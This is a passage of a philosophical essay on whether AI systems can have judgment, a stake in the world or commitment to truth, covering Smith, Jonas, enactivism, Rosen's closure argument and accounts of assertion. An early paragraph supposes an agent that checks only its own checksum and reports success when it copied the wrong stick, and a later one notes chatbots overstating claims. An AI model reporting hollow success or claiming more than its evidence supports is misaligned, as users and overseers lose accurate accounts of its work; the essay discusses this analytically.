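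A more elaborate program could behave as though a stick and its number were different things. Suppose it keeps a history of every stick on an office network, and one day two sticks show the same number at once. The program infers that at least one is a forgery, searches its records for the first sign of something odd, marks everything copied since then as doubtful, and prompts Ana to bring in her stick. Smith was right that an ordinary copy command can't do this, but his example gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't.

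Smith could reply that the program's records are about Ana's stick only because people interpret them that way, a reply that relies on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He could also reply that it makes no difference to the program whether it marks the right files, which relies on the claim that computers have no stake in anything. Either reply might be correct, but neither depends on the stick having been swapped.

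An agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks by running commands) could also check its own work. After copying the file, it might read the copy back and compare its checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, with that of the original. The checksums would match, because the trickster's stick works. The agent would have verified that it carried out the command, which was never in doubt. Checks based on the same description as the task repeat any errors in that description.

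Suppose instead that the agent looks at what else is on the stick, finds a stranger's holiday photographs where Ana's thesis should be, and stops to ask her. Nobody had told it that holiday photographs would mean it had the wrong stick. This goes beyond checking the serial number and is close to what we would want from a careful human assistant. It could still be a habit the model picked up from text about careful assistants. The agent would show stronger evidence of deference if all its checks had passed but it kept looking because it had some reason to doubt them, even though reporting success would have been easier.

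### An ideal that people often miss

The trickster takes objects to be objects as well as anyone does, because his trick depends on knowing that the stick in the slot is no longer Ana's. But Smith also used "judgment" in its everyday sense, for what people lack when they ignore consequences or fail to uphold "the highest principles of justice and humanity", and the trickster lacks judgment in this sense. Keer could not tell how to connect the fairly specific ideas about objects with this much larger ideal. Her confusion seems justified, since a system could meet the technical definition without being at all wise.

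People often fail to meet the larger ideal, and Smith accepted this. He told Brocklehurst (2018), in *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, that we shouldn't presume people do their present tasks well, and gave driving as an example. He hoped AI might prompt us to expect more of people. When critics complained about the state of public debate, he took it as a sign that they still remembered the norms of judgment.

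This is a reasonable answer to the question of what judgment is, since somebody who reasons badly today may still be capable of reasoning well. But it is a weak guide to who should make a decision, which also depends on how often people use this capacity and how much harm they do when they don't. Hauser points out that racism and sexism were in people long before they were in algorithms, so putting a person into an automated process may not add any judgment to it. Wilson thinks human judgment could have prevented some of the six deaths by then attributed to self-driving cars. But that number means little unless we know how far the cars had driven and how many people human drivers would have killed over the same distance.

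Another worry is that Smith's appeal to judgment may be one more case of people redefining intelligence as machines catch up. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet held that calculation was the foundation of all intellectual operations, and people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius. Once machines could calculate, people commonly called calculation mindless. In the 1920s fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new environments and learning, all of which AI now does to an impressive degree.

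Smith has a fair defence against this. His ideal resembles *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom, and Haugeland's complaint dates from 1979, long before machines could do most of these things. It is also unclear how much depends on the word "intelligence". The Copenhagen abstract describes reckoning and judgment as two kinds of intelligence, while the book denies that reckoning systems will lead to "genuine" intelligence.

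More seriously, Smith does not say what a machine would have to do to persuade him. Mitchell lists achievements of reckoning, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation, and she thinks his 2019 verdict still stands. Schrier wrote in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021) that no existing algorithm could, even in principle, balk at an impossible input. Today a chatbot will often object if a user asks it to convert −300°C, which is below absolute zero. Smith's defenders can say that this isn't real balking, but then they are no longer pointing to something machines can't do.

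Smith wrote that he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would start to expect human thought to be more like it. To heed the first warning, we also need a test for which situations call for judgment. Smith told Brocklehurst that a machine should calculate pi to a million decimals and that a person should teach ethics to schoolchildren. For X-rays, he suggested that AI might soon classify the image while an experienced doctor worked out what it meant for the patient's life.

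These examples are sensible, but they don't give us a test for which tasks need judgment, and the X-ray example suggests that many tasks need both reckoning and judgment. Many human jobs already consist largely of reckoning. We also can't sort tasks by how well machines do them, because a task may come to look like reckoning only after a machine has succeeded at it. Nor can we say that political decisions need judgment and technical ones don't, because some decisions are both, such as whose scans a hospital reads first.

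Smith's own rule was to use reckoning systems only where people are prepared to take responsibility for the categories, the data and every step of inference. This avoids sorting the tasks, but nobody can follow every step of a large neural network's calculation, so it is hard to see how anyone could honestly take responsibility for each one.

Some utilitarians would reject the division. They think the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, so a moral decision is in effect a very difficult sum. A machine with good data might do the sum better than a person, whose attachments tend to bias the result. Smith's ethical ideal gives him only a weak reply, because he assumes the ideal more than he defends it. His point about objects is a stronger reply. The data describe particular people and may be wrong about them, as the rule about boiling water was wrong for the patient with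 the infected kidney, and somebody has to be ready to find this out. A utilitarian can accept that and still deny that the machine doing the sum has to be the one that cares.

Hauser raises a different problem, that algorithms increasingly create part of the world to which judgment is supposed to defer. A credit score is now a fact about someone's life. But this conflates two facts about a loan applicant. One is that she has a low score and lenders will charge her more because of it. The other is whether she would repay the loan, which the score can predict incorrectly. A lender can defer to both facts, but only the second gives the lender a reason to correct the score.

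### What Smith leaves open

Smith left open the possibility that AI could have judgment. Schrier reports that Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments do not rule out genuinely intelligent AI in theory. Smith even expected that we would soon have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design". So he treats it as a general truth that understanding requires caring about the world and having something at stake, but his claim that computers have no stake covers only the systems that people had built or proposed by 2019. And he wrote only that "most" of the systems we construct represent the world in ways that matter to us and not to them.

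Mitchell extends this to current chatbots. She says they can talk about their beliefs and desires but don't have any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith's book gives reasons to think that a system with nothing at stake would fall short of judgment, but Mitchell is right to qualify her claim about chatbots as her own view, because the book gives no method for finding out whether anything is at stake for a system.

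Smith also does not explain how a machine could acquire a stake. He thought that no approach to AI had even begun to address what "constructing or developing judgment" would involve. The word "developing" may be significant, because he believed that people had worked out judgment over thousands of years and in many cultures. No infant has it, so a machine might also have to be brought up to have it, though Smith saw nobody trying to do this.

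Schrier suggests that computers may lack a body that can suffer the consequences of a decision, rather than the intelligence to make one. As he reads Smith, all living creatures have some commitment to the world, because those that get it badly wrong may die. This commitment differs from the causal contact that Smith found insufficient, since a robot hand can grip a USB stick but cannot starve. But a worm can also die if it gets its surroundings wrong, and it presumably has no concept of a particular object as distinct from whatever fits a description. If Schrier is right about the body, being alive might give a creature a stake in the world, but judgment would also require a good deal of learning.

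## The view that only living things have anything at stake

The idea that being alive gives a creature a stake in the world goes back at least to *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) by Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's. Jonas started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism lasts by replacing its matter, and it dies if the exchange stops. As Di Paolo explains in *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, this gives the organism both freedom and need. It is free because it can exchange its particles for others of the same kind, and it has needs because it must keep getting those particles from its surroundings.

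Once a creature needs things, differences in its surroundings matter to it, because some things help it to live and others don't. Jonas concluded that even a microbe has an interest in how its dealings with the world turn out. Animals that move must cross a distance and wait before they get what they need, and he thought desire and fear arose in that gap. He allowed that machines can seek goals, but in Di Paolo's summary a machine's purposes are derived and "do not feed back into its constitution". For example, a thermostat doesn't fall apart if it fails to warm the room.

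Jonas thought we can know that things matter to a microbe because we are organisms too and have felt need ourselves. A disembodied mind might describe metabolism perfectly and still doubt that it involved any concern. Critics have objected that Jonas was projecting human inwardness onto other things. *Encounter and Otherness* finds this criticism partly misguided, but agrees that his 1966 book says too little about how we encounter other organisms. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, also questions whether "freedom" is the right word for what organisms have.

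Our inside knowledge of being alive seems a good reason to think that a hungry dog wants food, but a much weaker reason to think that a bacterium does. We also can't learn much about machines from it. If only living things can recognise concern, and they do so through what they share with other living things, then our failure to recognise concern in a computer is poor evidence that there is none.

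### Deriving a norm from self-maintenance

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described much the same process in more neutral terms and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that holds them together. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and Di Paolo later combined this idea with Jonas's to form what they call the enactive approach to the mind. On this approach, what keeps an organism alive is good for it and what threatens its survival is bad, so sugar has value only to organisms that can live on it.

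A norm based only on survival would be crude, since an organism is either alive or dead. In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo therefore added that organisms can regulate themselves in response to how things are going. Dying takes time, which leaves room for this regulation. Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a simple metabolism, in a model that Jaeger and colleagues describe, and found a zone between stable life and death where the system is slowly dying but can still last for a while, so it can do better or worse there.

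Enactivists use the term "precariousness" for an organism's constant need to maintain itself. But a candle flame seems precarious too. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it goes out when the wax is gone, yet hardly anyone thinks this matters to the flame. The usual reply is that a flame doesn't make its own parts. It also burns its fuel as fast as it can, whereas organisms store energy and look for more.

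These differences explain why organisms last longer than flames, but not why lasting should matter to them. Oil is good for an engine, but nobody thinks the engine minds running out of it. Enactivists can answer that oil is good for the engine only because drivers want it to run, while sugar is good for a bacterium regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, the bacterium's standard, unlike the thermometer's, doesn't come from an interpreter, but this doesn't show that the bacterium cares about meeting it.

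### Large worlds and small worlds

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. It uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of chess, the possible situations, moves and goals are all clear from the start. In a large world, one must first work out what the problem is. For example, a woman who finds her front door open when she gets home has to work out whether to think about burglars, the wind or her forgetful son before she can estimate any probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms live in a large world, and that algorithms, which follow exact rules for manipulating symbols, can exist only in small ones.

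Relevance depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through water as though it were syrup. A porpoise is barely affected by how thick water is, but needs a body shape that suits the way water flows. The physics is the same for both, and we couldn't work out which of the water's properties matter from a description of the water alone.

They argue that no algorithm could solve this problem in general. It would have to search through everything that might be relevant, but nobody can make a complete list of such things, and relevant things share no property that would let a program pick them out. A further rule for narrowing the search would need its own list, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because something has to recognise which rule suits the situation. Hubert Dreyfus had raised a similar objection to early AI.

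This is a good argument against a complete theory of relevance, but organisms don't have one either. Jaeger and colleagues stress that living things use strategies that work well enough, and often get things wrong. An algorithm would only have to do as well. They also compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison does little to support their argument, because nobody has shown that a bacterium or a person can do what such a system can't.

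It is also unclear what makes a world small. A fixed set of possible inputs doesn't make the problems behind them well defined. A chatbot receives only strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a letter to an advice columnist is also a string of characters from a fixed alphabet, and the letter writer's problem may be as ill-defined as any. A bacterium also has a limited number of receptor types.

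### Goals and fragility

On this view, a feature of a situation is relevant to a creature if it helps or hinders something the creature is trying to do. So if nothing were good or bad for a system, nothing could be relevant to it. Jaeger and colleagues infer that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance, rather than failing at it.

They think organisms have goals of their own because their parts depend on one another in a way biologists call closure. Mossio, in *Closure, causal*, defines closure as an arrangement in which a system's processes produce and maintain one another, and together help determine the conditions under which the whole can exist. Enzymes, for example, speed up a cell's chemical reactions without being used up, and some of those reactions produce more enzymes. Jaeger and colleagues say that such a system has at least one goal, to go on producing itself, and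 that nobody had to give it that goal. Machines, by contrast, get their purposes from outside.

They add that a creature must also be motivated to pursue its goals, and that motivation ultimately comes from fragility. They see no reason for a system to act if it can't die or at least be damaged, which is why they think somebody else always has to start an algorithm.

But suppose a woman became immortal and could no longer be hurt. She would presumably still want her sick daughter to recover. One could object that grief would still hurt her if her daughter died, but she would grieve because she already cares about her daughter. Jaeger and colleagues might say that she could never have come to care if she had not once been mortal. The example can't refute that claim about where motives come from, but it does suggest that a being can go on caring when its own survival is no longer at risk.

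It is also unclear what "motivated" means. The paper's simplest case is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient by changing how its flagella move. According to the paper, the bacterium intends nothing, is aware of nothing and has few alternatives. Yet the paper says that you can't find anything relevant unless you "truly want or desire" something. If a bacterium can want sugar without awareness, we need a reason other than lack of awareness to deny that a chess program wants to win. If wanting requires awareness, then bacteria don't want anything, and being fragile isn't enough to make something capable of wanting.

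### Whether an algorithm could capture an organism

In the final step of their argument, Jaeger and colleagues claim that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. A creature's goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, it may meet a toxin, which gives it something new to avoid. They also think that nobody could list in advance all the possibilities that evolution will open up. Most of the dispute concerns their claim that the parts of an organism are "collectively impredicative".

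In logic, an impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example, since she is in the room whether or not anybody describes her that way. The parts of a cell, however, depend on one another to exist and to work. Enzymes work only in the right internal conditions, the membrane helps to maintain those conditions, and enzymes help to make the membrane. The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls this the starting problem, because no part can start working until the others do.

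The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen concluded from such circles that no computer could simulate an organism. Jaeger and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a computer could approximate one but never capture it completely. They are less cautious about the hope that purely algorithmic systems will think and act like people, which they call a "pipe dream". They close by saying of the meaning and value of life, "No machine will ever understand that". In a companion paper, Jaeger (2023) made the weaker claim that true artificial general intelligence was "extremely unlikely" within the current framework of AI research.

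Even if organisms are not computers, it doesn't follow that no computer could have goals of its own. A kidney is not a dialysis machine, but both clean blood. To reach that conclusion about computers, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that whatever computation leaves out is also what gives an organism its goals.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, dispute Rosen's reason for thinking that organisms can't be simulated. His model has three functions. Metabolism, *f*, turns raw materials *A* into a network of products, *B*. Repair, *Φ*, uses *B* to make *f*. And *B* has a second job, which Rosen called replication, in which it uses *f* to make *Φ*:

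*f*(*A*) = *B*, *Φ*(*B*) = *f*, *B*(*f*) = *Φ*

The system takes in materials from outside, but it makes everything that acts on them. Rosen argued that a computer simulating this circular organization would fall into an infinite regress.

Mossio and colleagues rewrote the equations in the λ-calculus, a notation for computable functions in which the same expression can be a function in one place and an input or output in another. If (*fA*) means *f* applied to *A*, then substituting the equations into one another leaves a single equation:

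*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

This defines *f* in terms of itself, but computer scientists have a standard way of solving such equations. For any function *G*, an operator called *Y* produces an expression *YG* that *G* leaves unchanged, so *G*(*YG*) = *YG*. Let *G* be the function that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). Then *f* = *YG* is a solution, and *B* and *Φ* follow from it. A programmer could build the circle from three programs, each of which outputs the next.

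They also denied that Rosen's circle is impredicative in the logician's sense, and pointed out that some impredicative systems are computable. They suggested that part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a computation. Rosen required a computation to stop eventually, which the circle never does, but the standard theory of computation includes programs that never stop.

Their solution proves only that a computable version exists, and they did not claim that it was biologically interesting. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) treats it as uncontroversial that organisms must make their own catalysts, and says the argument has been about whether this rules out simulation. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes a simple system of Rosen's kind running on a computer.

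In a footnote replying to Mossio and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues accept the result and agree that computability is not the issue. But they say that programs rewriting symbols differ from parts that physically build one another, and that organisms can't be completely formalised. Mossio and colleagues had already conceded the point about physical parts. In a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, a reading head carries out every step, and nobody has built a Turing machine that makes its own reading head.

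The footnote is correct that a simulated cell doesn't build the computer it runs on. But if the objection is that no formal description captures everything about an organism, the same is probably true of a hurricane or a laptop. The problem of getting started doesn't set organisms apart either. A bacterium never has to solve it, because it inherits working parts from its parent cell, and a programmer can likewise start a simulation with all the parts in place.

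The circle is also less puzzling when we consider time, because the enzymes a cell has now make the ones it will have later. In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, Korbak (2023) objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging in time and independent of what they are made of, which enactivists can't accept. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) have since added time to Hofmeyr's model of the cell.

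Organisms may still be uncomputable for some other reason. Mossio and colleagues mention chaotic processes, which a digital simulation can't follow exactly. But the weather is chaotic too, and it has no goals. Even a perfect simulation wouldn't show that computers can have goals, since we could still ask whether a simulated bacterium loses anything when its simulated sugar runs out. Whether organisms are computable therefore seems to have little bearing on whether a computer could have anything at stake.

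### Trained goals and evolved goals

Jaeger and colleagues need a separate reason to think that no computer could have goals of its own. They say that a machine always responds to a "predefined and externally imposed" target. But a bacterium didn't choose its targets either. It swims towards sugar because ancestors that did so tended to survive, and they trace the difference between good and bad for a bacterium to trial and error over countless generations. Training a model also works by trial and error. If training imposes goals on a model, it is hard to see why evolution doesn't impose them on a bacterium.

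One difference is that developers choose what to reward, while evolution has no purposes. But suppose a biologist built a bacterium from synthetic DNA and designed it to seek sugar. It would starve without food, as a natural bacterium would, and the two might be identical molecule for molecule. If both have goals of their own, then a system can have its own goals even if someone designed it. If only the natural one does, then a creature's goals depend on its history as well as its organisation, whereas the paper bases them on organisation. Daniel Dennett would say that both bacteria, like people, derive their purposes from whatever designed them.

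A better answer comes from Jonas's remark about machines. The sugar a bacterium finds helps rebuild the bacterium, including the parts it used to find the sugar. A chatbot's correct answer does nothing to repair the chips it runs on. A model's answers do change its parameters during training, so success affects what the model becomes. But the developers' software makes those changes, and other people supply the electricity and replace the hardware regardless of what the developers reward.

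If this is the difference that matters, the conclusion about computers must be narrower. Today's systems would lack goals of their own because people make and maintain them, not because they compute. The argument would not exclude a machine that found its own energy and rebuilt its own parts, even if an ordinary computer controlled it. Jaeger and colleagues could insist that such a machine would be alive, but then they would concede that a computer can be part of something with a stake.

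The restriction to self-maintaining systems is also questionable, because animals pursue some goals at the expense of their own survival. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and then die, so spawning is about the worst thing they can do by the enactivists' first norm. Marcos notes that Jonas had left reproduction out of his account of organisms. Di Paolo finds that Jonas never settled whether sex and care for offspring get their value from metabolism, or whether evolution can create new values or only reshape those that metabolism provides. Di Paolo sees that this affects machines, since a system without a metabolism might have purposes of its own if values can arise in another way.

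Either answer is a problem for the biological view. If evolution can create values that don't serve the creature's survival, then selection can produce new goals, and defenders of the view need to explain why training can't. If all values come from metabolism, they need to explain how De Luc's four weeks with his flask served his metabolism. Jaeger and colleagues could say that a creature must be alive before it can value anything, and that it may then come to value things besides survival, including truth. This is plausible for animals, but it would make life a precondition for caring about truth without explaining how such caring arises.

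They don't think a stake in truth arises with life itself. On their account, a bacterium can fail to find food but is too simple to have a false picture of the world, because that requires the ability to treat the world as being some way it may not be. Jonas thought truth and falsehood enter experience even later, only when human beings make images of things. So if bacteria have a stake in anything, it is in sugar and toxins rather than truth, since they have no beliefs to get right.

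## Commitment as answering to other speakers

A stake in truth might come from other people rather than from metabolism. In *What Hegel Has to Teach Us about AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Jensen Suther follows Hegel in contrasting people with other animals. He argues that a lion maintains itself according to ends set by its species, which it can't question, while people also live by shared norms that they can challenge and revise. In his view, driving well partly requires being able to justify one's driving to others on the road. Suther also thinks that only living things can be intelligent, but one could accept his point about norms without accepting that. Commitment would then be a relation between speakers that doesn't require a body or any particular feeling.

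Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the bank is open on Sundays. As Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, she is then responsible to him for this being true and for having a good reason to say it. He may plan his Sunday around it and pass it on to his wife. If he finds the bank shut, he can demand an explanation from her, which a stranger who only overheard her normally couldn't do. She has this responsibility whether or not she cares about banks, just as a bored clerk in a tourist office owes visitors true answers as much as an enthusiastic one does.

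FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between programs, let a program send an "inform" message only if it believed the content. According to *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), this rule made every well-formed message sincere by definition, and nobody could check from outside whether a program complied. Some later versions therefore defined messages by the social commitments they create instead.

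### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, gave a detailed account of such commitments in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes it as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment and may also have an entitlement, roughly the right to make the claim. Speakers usually have this right by default, but must give reasons after a reasonable challenge. Everyone in the conversation keeps score of everyone else's commitments and entitlements. Understanding a claim means being able to keep this score, by working out what else the speaker must now accept and whether she had good grounds.

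Suppose Maya, Tom and Priya are making tea in a mountain hut. Their commitments change as follows:

| Move | Maya's commitments | Tom's commitments | Priya's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya says the water in the kettle is at 100°C. | It is at 100°C. | None | None |
| Tom takes her word for it and tells Priya the water is hot enough for black tea, which needs 95°C. | Same | It is at 100°C, which is hot enough for tea. | None |
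| Priya asks Maya how she knows. Maya says that it is boiling, and that water boils at 100°C. | It is at 100°C, it is boiling, and water boils at 100°C. | Same | None |
| Priya replies that the hut is at 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90°C. | Same, but without entitlement to 100°C | Same, but without entitlement | The hut is at 3,000 metres, and water boils there at about 90°C. |
| Maya accepts this and withdraws her claim. | It is boiling, at about 90°C. | Same, still without entitlement | Same |

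After Priya's objection, Maya is still committed to her claim of 100°C but has lost her right to it. Tom has also lost his right to the claim, though he has said nothing new, because he was relying only on Maya's authority. When she withdraws her claim, he remains committed to his until he withdraws it too.

Priya can report Maya's mistake in two ways. She can say that Maya thought the water was at 100°C, which Maya would have accepted at the time. Or she can use what she knows about altitude and say that Maya took water at 90°C to be at 100°C. Brandom uses the second kind of report to explain how a claim can be wrong about its object without the speaker realizing it.

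Maya could take part in all this without caring how hot the water was, so on this account answerability does not require concern for truth.

### Sanctions and reputation

Researchers usually test whether a program understands language by comparing its answers with the expected ones. By June 2023, the best system on SuperGLUE, a set of such tests, scored 91.3, against 89.8 for people. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) objects that these tests treat an answer as a symptom of understanding, which reveals a state inside the system, while in most real situations we take it as a signal, which offers a social commitment. When a computer turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know why, and who takes responsibility if the reasons are bad. Schlangen thinks researchers may be able to build systems that justify their answers, but he strongly doubts that commitment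 can ever be separated from human involvement.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue for a similar doubt in *AI assertion*. They hold that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and other speakers can sanction it when it gets them wrong. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement. A model further trained for correctness may meet the first, but still doesn't meet the second.

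Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter can be sanctioned only if other speakers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) quotes their example of a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It is sensitive to its record in a way, but nobody would say they had punished it. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots are in the same position. Users can learn how far to trust a chatbot, and training on people's ratings can change what it does, but a low rating isn't bad for it because it has no interests. They suggest that it would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

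Browning (2024), in *Personhood and AI*, also denies that language models understand us, and Williams and Bayne cite him as another philosopher who stresses that the models lack interests of their own. It is also hard to find a lasting person to hold to account. A chatbot that withdraws a claim in one conversation may repeat it to somebody else a minute later, because withdrawing it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Many copies may be running at once, and the developer may replace them all next month, so if a chatbot promises to be more careful, it is hard to say who has promised. *Bullshit chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, makes the related complaint that a serious apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and helps to repair trust, while a chatbot apologises because it echoes what people say.

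The lack of a lasting person seems easier to fix than the lack of interests, because a developer could give one system a name, a permanent memory and a public record of its mistakes. The lack of interests also raises a problem for the account itself, which was supposed to explain assertion without caring. If losing credibility has to be bad for a speaker, and this requires the speaker to care about something, then assertion requires caring. But the speaker could care about reputation and not truth, like a kettle manufacturer who corrects wrong figures only to keep customers.

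Even this much may not be necessary. Suppose a dying woman who no longer minds what anyone thinks of her tells her son where she has hidden her will. Losing credibility wouldn't be bad for her, but she has still told him something, and he is entitled to rely on it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she belongs to a practice that sanctions people in general, and that she learned to speak in it. That seems right, but then a speaker needs only the right kind of history or membership, and doesn't need to have something to lose each time she speaks.

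### Degrees of commitment

Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, locate commitment inside the speaker instead. They arrange commitment to the truth of a proposition *p* on a scale:

⟨*p*, MUST *p*, MIGHT *p*⟩

Someone who says "It is raining" is fully committed to that claim. "It must be raining" expresses partial commitment, and "It might be raining" expresses only the trivial commitment of not ruling out rain. A person watching the rain through a window wouldn't say "It must be raining", because "must" indicates that the speaker is inferring that it is raining and doesn't know.

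Giannakidou and Mari say that speakers base these judgements on *C*, the evidence and information they have from outside, and *B*, their private beliefs, desires and preferences. *μ*(*p* | *C* ∩ *B*) measures how likely a speaker takes *p* to be in light of both, and it is close to 1 when she finds *C* reliable. They grant that ChatGPT has *C* in the form of text, but they say it has no *B* and can't compare its text with the world. They conclude that it only mimics a judgement about truth.

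The lack of *B* seems less important than they suggest. By their own account, private preferences play no part in plain factual claims. Someone who hates Russian writers can still truthfully report that Ariadne read *War and Peace*. At most, lacking *B* would prevent a chatbot from having an opinion about whether the novel is a masterpiece. Their point about the world is more serious, but it is about how words get their meaning and would apply less clearly to a system with a camera.

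On a social account, the scale also measures how much a speaker has to answer for. A forecaster who said it might rain has little to answer for if the day is dry. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe the problem with claiming more than the evidence supports. Readers may treat the claim as settled and draw further conclusions from it, which the writer never has to answer for. A chatbot that leaves out a "might" can mislead a great many readers in this way.

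### The case for granting machines a status

If commitments are statuses that speakers attribute to one another, perhaps people can attribute them to machines. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, some chatbots have the function of giving true information. Second, they seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and people worry about falsehoods only when they are stating facts. Third, when a user challenges a claim, they often defend it, explain it or take it back, as we expect speakers to do. Experiments could test how consistently they do this. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* argues more boldly that much of intelligence is social and consists in dialogue, which suggests that taking part in conversation well could be a large part of being intelligent.

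Williams and Bayne think chatbots make proto-assertions, which resemble assertions but fall short of them. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when somebody asks what she did today. She may only partly understand the word and know little about what her listener believes, and losing credibility isn't clearly bad for her, but it would be odd to say that she is doing nothing like asserting. Chatbots have different strengths and weaknesses from the toddler's. The thermometer with the button doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't explain or defend its readings and doesn't understand what they mean.

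Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees, since someone has either promised or she hasn't. Williams and Bayne could reply that the abilities behind a promise develop gradually even if the obligation doesn't. At some point other people must decide whether to treat a child as bound by her word, much as the law sets an age at which people can sign contracts.

The comparison with toddlers has a weakness, though. Adults treat "zoo!" as a claim partly because doing so helps the child learn to answer for what she says. Correcting a chatbot has no lasting effect on it unless it keeps a memory of the conversation or its developers train it on what the user said.

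Fenoglio rejects the behavioural case altogether. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and in which you bear the consequences. In his view, no behaviour could show that a system occupies this position, however capable it becomes. He leaves open whether future institutions could provide it. But if commitment depends on this position, he can't treat the asymmetry between people and machines as permanent without showing why no institution could remove it.

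Suppose a hospital employs a diagnostic system under the system's own name, publishes its errors, and lets a panel suspend it if it makes too many. Doctors could challenge the system's claims, and it could defend or withdraw them. Fenoglio might say that suspending the system is only switching off a faulty tool. To show this, he would have to explain why the consequences fall on the hospital and not on the system, and the obvious reason is that nothing is bad for the system.

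### Who answers for a chatbot

Chatbots might instead speak for somebody else. Williams and Bayne describe an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Similarly, a company, rather than its chatbot, could be committed to what the chatbot tells a customer. This fits some cases well. When a police department uses a program to issue traffic fines, the department is committed to what the program says.

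General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because nobody at the company has read or endorsed most of what they write. Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma about treating chatbots as proxies. A proxy who reads out a script asserts nothing himself, and seems too limited to be a good model for a chatbot. A proxy who is free to interpret his employer's wishes makes assertions about what his employer thinks, which takes the same abilities any speaker needs, so a chatbot of this kind would already have to be a speaker.

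Löhr presses the objection with an imaginary assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after its owner takes it home. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if the assistant wrongly tells him that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be unreasonable to blame Amazon, which couldn't predict or control that sentence and had warned that the device would make mistakes. So there is a commitment that nobody answers for. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they don't speak, which would leave us with no language for what they do.

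This argument gives too much weight to prediction. An employer can't predict every sentence her sales staff will say, but she may still have to answer for what they tell customers. Amazon might escape blame for the weather report because it warned the owner not to rely on the device, but then there is less of a commitment for anyone to answer for. The second option is also less mysterious than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock "says" it is noon without thinking that the clock has made a commitment.

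A company that does accept responsibility may also provide much of what we want from concern for truth, by checking claims and bearing the consequences of its mistakes. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that automated speech in public debate should rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on confidence alone. That could be worth doing whether or not the machine itself is committed to anything.

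### Taking responsibility

Being held responsible by other people is not enough to commit a speaker to a claim. If a village blamed its weathervane for a bad forecast and took it down, the weathervane would still not have been committed to anything. The philosopher René van Woudenberg and his colleagues, whom Löhr quotes, say that to assert something is to confer a responsibility on oneself. A speaker must at least be able to recognise that a challenge is directed at her own claim, and that she has to answer it or give the claim up. The bored clerk can do this without caring about the answer, so this kind of responsibility requires less than Haugeland asked of scientists.

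But if everyone responded only to complaints, the practice would correct only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If Priya hadn't known about the altitude, all three would have gone on believing that the water was at 100°C, with perfect scores. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask although nobody had demanded that he justify the boiling point of water. Some people have to look for errors that nobody has pointed out, even if not every speaker does. A machine might therefore take part in the practice as the clerk does, but it couldn't replace everyone who cares.

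*Honest but Wrong* (2026) points out that someone who sincerely says something false, discovers the mistake and keeps quiet doesn't break a rule that only requires honesty when speaking. It therefore adds a duty of honesty that persists over time, under which the speaker must retract the claim. American lawyers already have a similar duty. Professional rules require them to correct a false statement of material fact or law that they have made to a court, without waiting for the other side to notice. But a chatbot that gave someone the wrong dose yesterday usually can't contact them today to correct it, even if it now gives everyone else the right dose.

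## The case that there is no principled gap

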